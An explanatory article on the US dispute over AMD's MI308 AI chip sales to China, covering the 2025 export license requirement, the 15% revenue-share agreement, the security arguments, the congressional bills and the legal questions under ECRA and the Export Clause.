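# Lisa Su, AMD and the dispute over MI308 chip sales to China under a 15% revenue share

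## From the April 2025 license requirement to the August agreement

In April 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump halted sales to China of two artificial intelligence (AI) chips, Nvidia's H20 and the MI308 from Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), on national security grounds. In August it agreed to license the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Supporters of export controls and members of Congress objected that the government was selling a security safeguard, and critics doubted that it could lawfully charge for an export license. Trump says he bargained over the price with Nvidia's chief executive. AMD's account comes mainly from its financial filings and calls with stock analysts.

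Lisa Su is AMD's chair and chief executive. The Taipei Times ranks the company as the second-largest maker of AI processors, and SiliconANGLE's *AMD’s earnings fall short from China chip ban* (2025) describes it as "a distant second" to Nvidia. AMD sells its AI chips for data centers, including the MI308, under the brand name Instinct.

### Export licenses and weaker chips for China

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given country or customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for most commercial goods that also have military uses and decides on license applications. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover software and technology as well as goods, according to BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR*.

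Few exports need a license. Whether one does depends on the product's technical characteristics, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A company that needs a license can apply to BIS, which can approve, refuse or attach conditions, so the requirement is not formally a ban. But the company can't ship until BIS decides, and a slow decision stops sales just as a ban would.

BIS released its first performance limits for AI chips bound for China on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license only if it was both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia, which had a large share of the Chinese market, promptly released a modified chip that stayed within the limits. AMD had much less business there and said it did not expect the rule to affect it materially (Lee and Hawkins, *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip*, 2024).

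In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, a rule meant to catch chips that fell below the 2022 threshold but were still useful for training AI models. According to the National Law Review, the rule dropped the test of connection speed and kept the test of computing speed. It also added a limit on "performance density", which is computing speed divided by the area of the chip. The law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that without such a limit, a buyer could combine many small chips to match one restricted chip.

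BIS scores a chip's "total processing performance" by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits each one handles. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license. A chip that scores only 1,600 also needs one if its performance density is 5.92 or more; three such chips together would reach 4,800. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily also described a lower tier, which starts at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of 1.6 and at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2. To stay below these thresholds, a designer had to make a chip slower or spread its performance over more silicon.

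The H20 is the chip Nvidia made to fit under the 2023 limits, and the MI308 is AMD's counterpart. In early 2024, people familiar with the matter told Lee and Hawkins that AMD had asked the Commerce Department to clear a slower chip, the MI309, for Chinese customers, and that officials had found it still too powerful to sell without a license. AMD later told investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the second quarter of 2025 that a company can design a product below the thresholds and still have no assurance that BIS won't restrict it.

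### The April 2025 requirement

In April 2025 BIS began requiring a license to export the MI308 to China. It apparently did so through a private "is informed" letter, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025). In such a letter, a BIS official tells a company that certain shipments carry an unacceptable risk, such as diversion to a forbidden use, and the company then needs a license for them. BIS does not have to publish a new rule first. Miller Chevalier thought BIS had probably used a letter for speed, to prevent Chinese buyers from stockpiling chips while it worked out a new policy.

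The requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applied to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in one of those countries, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery elsewhere. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the requirement applied to the H20, the MI308 "and their equivalents", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

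Nvidia told its investors that the government had imposed the requirement because the H20 "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", and that officials had said it would last "for the indefinite future". AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the Securities and Exchange Commission dated April 15, gave no reason for the requirement. AMD said that it expected to apply for licenses but that "there is no assurance that licenses will be granted". It warned that it might have to take charges of up to about $800 million for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, compared with up to $5.5 billion for Nvidia.

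### The $800 million charge and the lost sales

AMD recorded about $800 million of inventory and related charges on the MI308 under cost of sales in the second quarter of 2025, which ended on June 28. An inventory charge is a loss that a company records when it expects to be unable to sell stock it has made or ordered. AMD's data center business reported an operating loss of $155 million for the quarter, but would have made a profit of about $645 million without the charges. The company's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products, was 43% instead of about 54%.

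AMD also expected to lose about $1.5 billion of revenue over 2025, including $700 million in the second quarter. Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, gave this estimate on the May 6 earnings call, according to MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Su added that the vast majority of the remaining loss would fall in the third quarter and very little in the fourth, because AMD had always planned to fill the end of the year with its newer MI350 chips, sold outside China.

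The $800 million charge is easy to confuse with the lost sales, because $1.5 billion less $700 million also leaves $800 million. On the May call, UBS analyst Timothy Arcuri asked about an additional $800 million, meaning sales still to be lost, after Hu had used the same number for the charge. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that the controls had cost AMD about $800 million in sales during the second quarter, but that figure was the charge, and AMD's estimate of lost sales for the quarter was $700 million. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ distinguished the charge from the lost revenue but attributed the charge to new US "tariffs" instead of the license requirement.

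Adding the charge to the lost revenue, for a total of $2.3 billion, would overstate the harm, because AMD would have had to deduct the chips' production cost from the revenue even if it had sold them. For stock already made, the missing revenue is the entire loss compared with AMD's plan, and the charge is the part of that amount that AMD had already spent.

The $1.5 billion came to just under 5% of the revenue Wall Street expected AMD to take in that year. China accounted for roughly a quarter of AMD's total revenue, according to RTÉ, so most of its Chinese business was evidently in other products. Su told analysts in May that the problem was "well contained" and that AMD had always expected some limits on leading-edge chips going to China.

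### The July reversal

In July Nvidia and AMD disclosed that Washington would let them resume sales of the H20 and the MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that month that the renewed Nvidia sales were linked to a trade agreement with China over rare earth magnets, according to the Associated Press report *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), published in Fortune. In April the government had instead cited supercomputers when it imposed the license requirement.

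The license requirement stayed in force, so "reversal" overstates the change for AMD. On the August 5 earnings call, Su said the Commerce Department had notified AMD that it was "moving forward with the review of our license applications" (AMD, 2025). This did not commit the department to approving them. Su expected shipments to resume as approvals came through, "subject to end customer demand and supply chain readiness". AMD forecast third-quarter revenue of about $8.7 billion, which included nothing from MI308 sales to China.

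Thomas O'Malley of Barclays asked what AMD had in stock and how renewed sales would compare with the revenue it had removed from its plans in the spring. Su gave no figure but said most of the MI308 inventory was still unfinished and would take "a couple of quarters" to run through, depending on when the licenses came. The Taipei Times took this to mean that AMD could not convert the written-down stock into revenue, but Su's answer described only a delay. AMD's shares fell about 5% in extended trading.

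Su was otherwise upbeat about Washington. She said AMD was in "a better position than we were 90 days ago", was working closely with the administration and wanted to sell the MI308 in China. She did not mention a payment to the government in her prepared remarks or in her answer to O'Malley. AMD did warn in its quarterly report that a license "may come with burdensome conditions that we cannot or decide not to fulfill". But that sentence appears among pages of general risk warnings, so it is weak evidence that the company expected the 15% share.

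### The August agreement

The agreement became public within a week of that call. On August 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. On August 8, the Commerce Department began issuing licenses for the H20. On August 10, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and AMD would pay 15% of its revenue from MI308 sales there. A person familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg the same terms that day and described them as part of a deal to secure export licenses (Lowenkron and Sasso, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025).

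Trump confirmed the arrangement at a press conference on Monday, August 11. He said he had wanted 20% of sales in exchange for Nvidia's licenses, but Huang had talked him down to 15%. "So we negotiated a little deal," he said about the H20, a chip he called obsolete. In the Associated Press's report of his account, he spoke only about Nvidia and mentioned nobody from AMD. AMD may have accepted the rate that Huang obtained.

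The first licenses also went to Nvidia. Lowenkron and Sasso mentioned licenses only for the H20, as did Oelofse (2025) in *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*. AMD's applications were under review on August 5, and neither report mentions BIS approving any of them by August 11, although the share of revenue AMD would pay for the licenses had been set by then.

AMD did not immediately respond to Bloomberg on August 10 or to the Associated Press and Reuters the next day. Nvidia said in a statement that it followed the government's rules and had not shipped H20s to China for months, but it would not discuss the terms. The evidence on those two days that AMD had agreed to pay therefore came from press reports citing unnamed sources and from Trump's confirmation. Su herself said publicly in December that AMD would pay.

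If AMD had made the $1.5 billion of sales it gave up for 2025, a 15% share would have come to about $225 million. Because the government was to take its share from revenue, it would take a larger part of the profit on a product with thin margins. If half the price of a chip is gross profit, for example, 15% of revenue is 30% of that profit. Hu had told analysts in May that the MI308's gross margin was at the low end for AMD's data center graphics chips.

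In the reports of August 10 and 11, neither Trump nor the companies named a law that allowed the government to collect the money. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said he would seek answers about the legal basis. Trump and the companies also did not explain how or how often the companies would pay, how revenue would be defined, or what the money was for. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the Commerce Department, spoke of "revenue for the Treasury" in Oelofse's report, but he was reacting to the press accounts and made his comment conditional on their accuracy. It was also unclear whether payment was a written condition of each license or a separate promise to the president. This mattered to AMD because failing to pay would violate export control law if payment was a license condition, but might not if it was a separate promise.

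## Whether the sales endangered US security

Critics of the August agreement objected both to selling the chips and to the payment. These objections need different evidence, because the payment doesn't change whether the MI308 would strengthen the Chinese military, and charging for licenses could corrupt export controls even if the chip is harmless. Members of Congress often made both objections in one letter, though the letters of July 2025 were mostly about Nvidia.

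### What the chips can do

The 2023 export limits capped how fast a chip could calculate but not how fast it could read from its memory, and Nvidia used that gap with the H20. The H20 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with fewer computing cores but with HBM3, a fast stacked memory, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Standard listings give the H20 96 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth, or read speed, of 4 terabytes per second.

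The MI308 is harder to describe because it is missing from AMD's *GPU hardware specifications* (2026), a public table that covers the unrestricted MI300X and its relatives, the MI325X and MI300A. The export rules do imply a ceiling on the chip's speed, since AMD designed it to stay below the performance score of 4,800 that required a license. At 16 bits per operation, that score means 300 trillion operations per second, less than a quarter of the speed AMD advertises for the MI300X. The MI300X figures below come from AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* and from a survey of AI chips, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

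| | H20 | MI308 | MI300X (unrestricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | Not in AMD's table | 192 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | Not in AMD's material above | 5.3 TB/s |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | About 148 trillion | Under 300 trillion (inferred from the license threshold) | 1,307 trillion |

Bandwidth matters because a language model normally writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads 4 terabytes per second can therefore give a single user at most about 57 tokens per second, however fast it does arithmetic. The same limit for the MI300X is about 76.

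The H20 is a poor chip for training a new model, where computing speed matters, but a good one for inference, which means running a finished model. Whether the same is true of the MI308 depends on how much of the MI300X's memory and bandwidth AMD kept when it slowed the chip down. Computing speed starts to matter in inference too when an operator uses each pass through the model's weights to advance many users' answers at once.

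### The military objection

On July 28, 2025, twenty former officials and policy analysts asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to keep blocking the H20. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, published their letter. The signers included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and analysts from think tanks such as the Hudson Institute and the Institute for Progress. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip" and said it beat even the banned H100 at inference. That is plausible for work limited by memory bandwidth, but it does not hold for training, where the H100's extra cores matter.

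The signers wrote that they "fully expect" the Chinese military to deploy the H20 and the models it supports. They cited Beijing's policy of adapting commercial technology for military use and a State Department statement that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had willingly supported military and intelligence work. This is decent evidence that the military would benefit from better Chinese AI, but the letter contains no example of the military using an H20.

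John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, had made a more detailed case in a letter ten days earlier (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that H20s had directly enabled DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Tencent had reportedly trained a model on H20s too, and Moolenaar thought it had almost certainly used a cluster of more than about 4,550 of them, enough to count as a supercomputer under US rules. If he was right, the supercomputer use feared in April had already happened.

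Rather than a complete ban, Moolenaar wanted the Commerce Department to allow sales of chips only slightly better than those China could make, with the limit rising as Chinese chips improved. In August he added a proposed cap on China's total AI computing power at 10% of America's, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). An MI308 sale could meet the first condition but still exceed the cap, because the cap counts all the chips together. He also warned that China might sell Iran AI-guided drone swarms, which he presented as feasible rather than as something already happening.

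Senate Democrats, including Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, objected in July to Nvidia's H20 sales and on August 15 to both Nvidia's and AMD's sales. In the August letter, six senators wrote that the chips could improve Chinese hypersonic weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

Neither Moolenaar's July letter nor the former officials' letter mentions AMD, and their examples don't easily apply to the MI308. The former officials put Chinese orders for the H20 at $16 billion. AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025, less than a tenth as much, so the MI308 would probably have added far less computing power. The comparison is rough because the chips' prices and the periods differ.

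Their argument about scarcity is also weaker for AMD, at least at first. They wrote that every H20 made for China used up components and factory capacity that could have gone into chips for American buyers. But AMD already had a stock of partly finished MI308s, and completing those would take much less capacity than making new ones. The argument would apply in full once AMD ordered more.

A January 2026 statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), described access to powerful chips as America's great advantage over China and credited "American companies like AMD and, especially, Nvidia" with designing them. Giving Nvidia more weight than AMD is about right for this dispute too.

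### The case for selling, and what China can make

Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Lutnick described it as well behind Nvidia's best chips. They were right relative to what American companies were buying, but Moolenaar argued that the relevant comparison was with the chips Chinese buyers could get in large numbers from Chinese makers.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, and others "already have an equivalent chip". If so, an American sale would give China little that it lacked. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted him in a letter to Lutnick, published by the House Select Committee on China Democrats (2025). They asked why the administration had restricted the H20 in April if Bessent was right, and concluded that it had misled Congress either then or in July.

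Even if Huawei had a comparable chip, that would not settle whether the sales endangered US security, because Huawei could not make many. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, estimated in June 2025 that the company could produce about 200,000 advanced chips that year. Moolenaar compared this with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to deploy, and noted that one data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI already held over 200,000. The 14 million may well include weaker chips. Still, the administration cannot easily dismiss Kessler's estimate, since it came from its own export control chief.

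Later evidence supports the same conclusion. In a December 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that factories in Taiwan and South Korea had apparently made Huawei's flagship chip (House Select Committee on China, *U.S. Winning the AI Race Against Weak Chinese Chip Sector*, 2025). If so, China's domestic manufacturing was weaker than even Huawei's best chip suggested. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Both men favor controls, and the 17 is a projection from company roadmaps.

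BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in 2024, and some experts see this memory as a choke point for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. The H20 comes with this memory attached, so licensing the chip gives Chinese buyers a component they could not freely import on its own. The MI308 would raise the same problem if AMD kept the MI300X's HBM3.

The better argument for selling is about the long run. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers on American technology, while a ban would give their business to Huawei. Nvidia's spokesperson drew a comparison with mobile networks, telling Export Compliance Daily (2025) that "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership." AMD did not respond to the same request for comment.

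Moolenaar agreed that American companies should build the world's AI infrastructure, but he did not want the world to adopt Chinese models trained on American chips. DeepSeek gives R1 away, so a chip sale that kept one Chinese developer using Nvidia chips could also help a Chinese model win users outside China.

The long-run argument is hard to rely on for two reasons. First, China set out to build a complete chip industry of its own in 2014, long before the AI chip limits, so it would presumably keep supporting Huawei even if Washington lifted every control. Second, Beijing influences what Chinese companies buy. The Congressional Research Service reports that after Washington approved the H20, the Chinese government raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip designed for China. This resistance weakens both sides' forecasts, because US approval can't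 keep Chinese developers on American chips, or do much to arm China, if Beijing steers buyers away from them.

Feith's figures count against the claim that controls were helping Huawei catch up, at least by mid-2026. But they compare the performance of individual chips, and Sacks was concerned about customers. Huawei could still sign up developers who have no alternative, even if its chips fell further behind.

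The argument about loyal developers is even weaker for AMD. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software rather than AMD's equivalent, ROCm. In independent tests the MI300X reached only about 620 trillion operations per second, under half its advertised speed, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* attributes the shortfall to immature AMD software. A Chinese company that switched from Huawei to the MI308 would be using an American chip, but not the software that keeps most developers with Nvidia.

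This evidence suggests that the H20 would have given Chinese AI a significant boost in 2025, and it doesn't support the administration's claims that the chip was obsolete or easily replaced. The case against the MI308 is weaker, because AMD's smaller sales suggest a smaller risk and the company's public table doesn't show how good the chip is at inference.

### Taking money for a license

Critics complained that export controls had become a bargaining tool before anyone mentioned the 15% revenue share. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy, and denied approving any to gain leverage in trade talks. A month later Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip" in talks with China, and Lutnick said they were part of the deal over magnets. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote that these statements contradicted Kessler's testimony.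 They also feared that allies would doubt American sincerity the next time the United States asked them to restrict sales to China.

The revenue share sharpened the complaint because the government itself would now be paid. Krishnamoorthi named both AMD and Nvidia in a statement that Windows Central quoted. "Export controls exist to protect America, not to generate revenue," he said. The six senators called the 15% "a commission on a sale of AI-enabling technology to our main global competitor".

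Moolenaar told Axios (2025) that "we should not set a precedent that incentivizes the Government to grant licenses" for technology that improves Chinese AI. He did not name the MI308, but his phrase "H-20 and equivalent chips" includes it.

Fifteen House Democrats objected to the revenue share in a September letter that named the MI308 (Office of Representative Linda Sánchez, 2025). If the chips pose an unacceptable risk, they wrote, "there is no percentage of sales that can justify endangering America's national security". The payment doesn't make a chip safer by, for example, stopping a buyer from passing it to the military, as an inspection might.

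Trump defended the arrangement by saying that he was giving the companies something of value and the country should get something back. "I want you to pay us as a country something," he recalled telling Nvidia. Bessent saw a model that the government could use elsewhere. Sánchez and her colleagues cited a Financial Times report of August 13 that he had suggested extending it to more industries. Trump and Bessent thus answered critics who thought the government was getting too little, but they confirmed the fears of those who worried about a precedent.

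A more careful defense is that export licensing involves judgment, and officials might have decided that the MI308's risk was small enough to accept, then asked for a share of a profitable sale. That defense is persuasive only if the security decision came first and was justified on its own. But the administration had cited supercomputers in April, magnets in July and money in August. An outsider can't tell from that sequence whether the payment followed a security review or replaced one.

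AMD would have paid about $225 million on the sales it gave up for 2025, too little to give the government much incentive to approve them. But in December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Meeks and Representative Gabe Amo objected that such a charge creates "a perverse incentive" to approve more chips, according to Amo's office. Approving a stronger chip for a larger share fits Moolenaar's warning, but it doesn't prove that money drove the decision. Trump may have wanted to allow the sales anyway and seen a chance to charge more.

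### Bills in Congress

In November 2025, Krishnamoorthi and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced the BIS License Fee Prohibition Act, which would require the government to return any fee charged in connection with an export license. Kamlager-Dove warned of licenses "sold to the highest bidder" (House Select Committee on China Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump's Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025). Under the bill, AMD could still sell the MI308 and would get its 15% back.

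The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before exporting to China and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, Lawfare reports. Its effect on AMD would have depended on which unfilled American orders counted. If only MI308 orders counted, AMD could easily have complied, because few American customers would want an MI308 when they could buy an MI300X. Counting orders for all of AMD's AI chips could have stopped the sales to China.

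Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act in December 2025. For 30 months, it would require the Commerce Department to deny licenses for chips more advanced than those China was already allowed to buy. The bill targeted stronger products such as the H200, and the MI308 would probably have remained eligible.

The AI OVERWATCH Act has gone further in 2026. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced it in the House in December 2025 with Moolenaar among the cosponsors, and Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April 2026. The Senate bill would ban exports of the most capable chips to countries such as China. For other advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to make formal certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a license, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the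 bill.

The House bill would almost certainly cover the MI308. It applies to data center chips whose memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip bandwidth total 1,700 gigabytes per second or more, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. The MI300X has a memory bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second, so the MI308 would fall below the threshold only if AMD had removed more than two-thirds of that. Under the Senate version, the chip would most likely need certification and notice rather than be banned outright, since Banks describes the ban as writing Trump's existing restrictions into law and Trump had agreed to MI308 sales. AMD would then wait at least another month for each approval, and officials would have to put their reasons on record.

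In July 2026 Banks got the act included in the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article that Banks's office reposted, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced its own version with bipartisan support. The act had still not gone as far as the GAIN AI Act, which the full Senate passed in October 2025 but negotiators later abandoned.

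## Whether the government may charge for an export license

Critics of the 15% revenue share rely mainly on a sentence in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute under which BIS grants export licenses, and on the Export Clause of the Constitution. Congress could amend ECRA to allow the charge, but it cannot authorize a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

### ECRA's ban on license fees

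Section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023) bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. The ban covers applications to export goods from the United States, reexport them between foreign countries or transfer them within a country.

How far the ban on fees reaches depends on the words "in connection with". A narrow reading would stop BIS from charging a filing fee but would not stop it from taking a share of revenue months later, once AMD has its license and has sold the chips. A broad reading would also cover any payment that a company has to promise in order to get a license, whenever the money is due. The broad reading is more convincing, because it would be strange for Congress to forbid a $100 filing fee but let the government demand millions of dollars for approval.

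Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, also reads the ban broadly, because the payments apply to the sales that the licenses authorize. Dong is a former litigator who works for an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. But courts do not seem to have interpreted the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), so it is hard to predict how a judge would rule.

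A challenger would also have to prove that the payment and the license were linked. That would be easy if BIS had written the 15% payment into AMD's license. If AMD had made a separate promise to the president, the challenger would need other evidence. The best public evidence is Trump's account of asking for money in exchange for licenses, but that account concerns Nvidia.

### Export taxes and user fees

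The Export Clause reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." Southern states had feared that a Northern majority in Congress would tax their exports, so the framers denied Congress any power to tax exports. Courts rarely had to apply the clause in the twentieth century, but the Supreme Court revived it with two decisions in the 1990s.

The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996). IBM had insured shipments to its foreign subsidiaries with foreign insurers, and the government taxed the premiums. The government argued that the tax was acceptable because it did not single out exports. The Court held, by six votes to two, that the clause forbids even a general, nondiscriminatory tax if it falls on goods on their way out of the country. The government had conceded that, under a 1915 precedent, a tax on insuring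 an export counted as a tax on the export itself, and the Court declined to overrule that precedent.

The Court has allowed Congress to tax goods before their journey abroad begins, as long as it does not tax them because they are going abroad. Congress can also tax an exporter's net income, so the government can collect ordinary corporate income tax on AMD's profit from the MI308. The 15% revenue share is different because AMD would owe it only on chips sold to China.

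Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the government's other defense, that a charge was a "user fee". The Export Clause allows user fees, which repay the government for a service. U.S. Shoe had paid the harbor maintenance tax, which was 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports. The money went into a fund for maintaining harbors, so the government could reasonably argue that exporters were getting a service in return.

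The Court unanimously rejected that argument. The cost of serving a ship depends on factors such as its size, how long it stays in port and how much dredging it needs, and the value of its cargo does not reliably indicate any of them. The justices contrasted the harbor tax with a charge the Court had upheld in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco companies had to buy a 25-cent stamp for each package they exported free of the domestic tobacco tax. The stamp helped prevent fraud, and it cost the same however much tobacco was in the package. The Court concluded that a lawful user fee must "fairly match" the exporter's use of the government's service.

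The 15% revenue share would fail this test. AMD would owe $15 million on a $100 million sale of MI308s and $150 million on a $1 billion sale, even if BIS had done the same work on both applications. The harbor tax on a $100 million cargo was only $125,000, and the Court still struck it down for exports.

ECRA further weakens the government's position because it forbids BIS to charge for reviewing license applications, the obvious service that BIS provides to AMD. The government would be describing a banned charge if it called the 15% a fee for that review, and a tax if it called the money general revenue. Derek Scissors, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, called it a tax in August 2025, telling the Associated Press that a share of sales revenue was about as standard as a tax gets.

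Dong adds an objection that depends on neither text. Only Congress can levy taxes, and the Supreme Court has distinguished fees that cover the cost of a particular service from charges that raise revenue. An official therefore needs a statute's authorization to raise revenue. This objection is hard to answer for the 15% share because Trump announced the charge without naming a statute.

### Defenses of the 15% share

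The administration gave little legal explanation in August 2025, though the Tax Policy Center thought officials seemed inclined to present the government as a sort of business partner to Nvidia and AMD. AMD later disclosed that the government had not published a regulation setting out the charge. Lawyers have therefore worked out most of the public defenses on the government's behalf, often to attack them.

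The government could argue that the payment was voluntary, since AMD could have refused to pay and given up the sales, and companies often agree to share revenue with partners. But a business partner normally contributes money, technology or customers. The government contributed only permission to sell a chip that AMD had been free to sell in China until April. The Supreme Court has also refused to decide Export Clause cases by what a charge is called. "We must regard things rather than names," it wrote in *Pace*, and it repeated the line in *U.S. Shoe*. AMD's agreement probably wouldn't cure the constitutional problem either, since the clause limits the government's power and a company can't expand that power by consenting.

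The government could also argue that the 15% is an ordinary license condition rather than a tax or fee. BIS routinely attaches conditions to licenses, but they typically reduce the risk of the export, for example by limiting who may use the product. Dong argues that the payment had nothing to do with national security or foreign policy, and cites Trump's remark about wanting Nvidia to pay the country. That remark would make it awkward for government lawyers to ask for the deference judges often show on security questions.

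The government's best defense against an Export Clause claim is that the chips may not ship from the United States. The H20 is made in Taiwan. If a chip goes from there straight to China, it is hard to see how anyone has exported it "from any State". Dong, who thinks the charge is illegal, concedes that some cases suggest the clause covers only goods shipped from American soil, and that the Supreme Court has not squarely decided the question. The IBM and U.S. Shoe cases both concerned goods leaving the United States. If AMD's MI308s also went directly from Taiwan to China, the government would have a good chance of defeating an Export Clause claim.

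Shipping the chips from outside the United States wouldn't avoid the Export Control Reform Act's fee ban, which also covers applications to ship products under American export controls from one foreign country to another. It also wouldn't give the president a statute authorizing the charge. Press coverage of the August agreement focused on the Constitution's ban on export taxes, but the fee ban looks like the stronger argument against the MI308 charge.

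### The January 2026 rule and tariff

When Trump approved H200 sales for a 25% share in December 2025, he said "the same approach" would apply to AMD and Intel. This time the administration published legal texts. It split the arrangement into a BIS rule on licenses, which does not mention a payment, and a Section 232 tariff, an import duty the president may impose on national security grounds under a 1962 trade law.

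The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been reviewing applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", which usually meant a refusal. Since January 15, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has considered them case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

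The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and must do so in the United States. Chips exported to China from outside the United States still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States to qualify for the easier review.

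On January 14, Trump signed a proclamation, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), that imposes a duty of 25% of a chip's value on imported chips, but only those in two narrow performance bands. The first band covers chips with a BIS performance score of 14,000 to 17,500 and memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second covers chips with a score of 20,800 to 21,100 and bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

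Importers don't pay the tariff on chips for American data centers, research, startups, public agencies or many other domestic uses. *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, therefore describes it as a tariff on chips for customers outside the United States. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund an importer can normally claim on goods it re-exports.

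Neither the proclamation nor the BIS rule's main provisions name the MI308. The chip is clearly outside the tariff, since AMD designed it to score below 4,800 and the lower band starts at 14,000. The bands are so narrow that the much faster MI300X seems to fall outside them too. Its score of about 20,900, by AMD's published figures, fits the upper band, but its memory bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second is too low.

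The MI308's position under the BIS rule is less certain. BIS says the rule covers chips "less advanced" than the H200, so the MI308's performance would not disqualify it. But AMD made the chip for China, and if it had no American customers for it, the chip would not meet the requirement that it be on sale in the United States. AMD's limit, which is half its American shipments, would also be zero. BIS apparently imposed the MI308's license requirement through a private letter, and could presumably keep deciding applications for it separately. The MI308 very likely remained under the August arrangement, which the January texts neither mention nor repeal.

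The two charges would treat a $100 million sale to China very differently:

| | 15% revenue share | 25% Section 232 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| AMD chip affected | MI308 | MI325X |
| What the government takes a percentage of | Revenue from the sale | Value of the chips when they enter the United States |
| Due on a $100 million sale | $15 million | $25 million, if the import value equals the sale price |
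| Due on $100 million of MI308s | $15 million | Nothing |

The $25 million is an upper estimate if AMD can declare an import value below the price its Chinese customer pays. With an import value of $60 million, for example, the tariff would be $15 million, the same as the revenue share. The tariff is also riskier than the revenue share because it comes due before the chips go on to China, so AMD would already owe it if the sale then collapsed.

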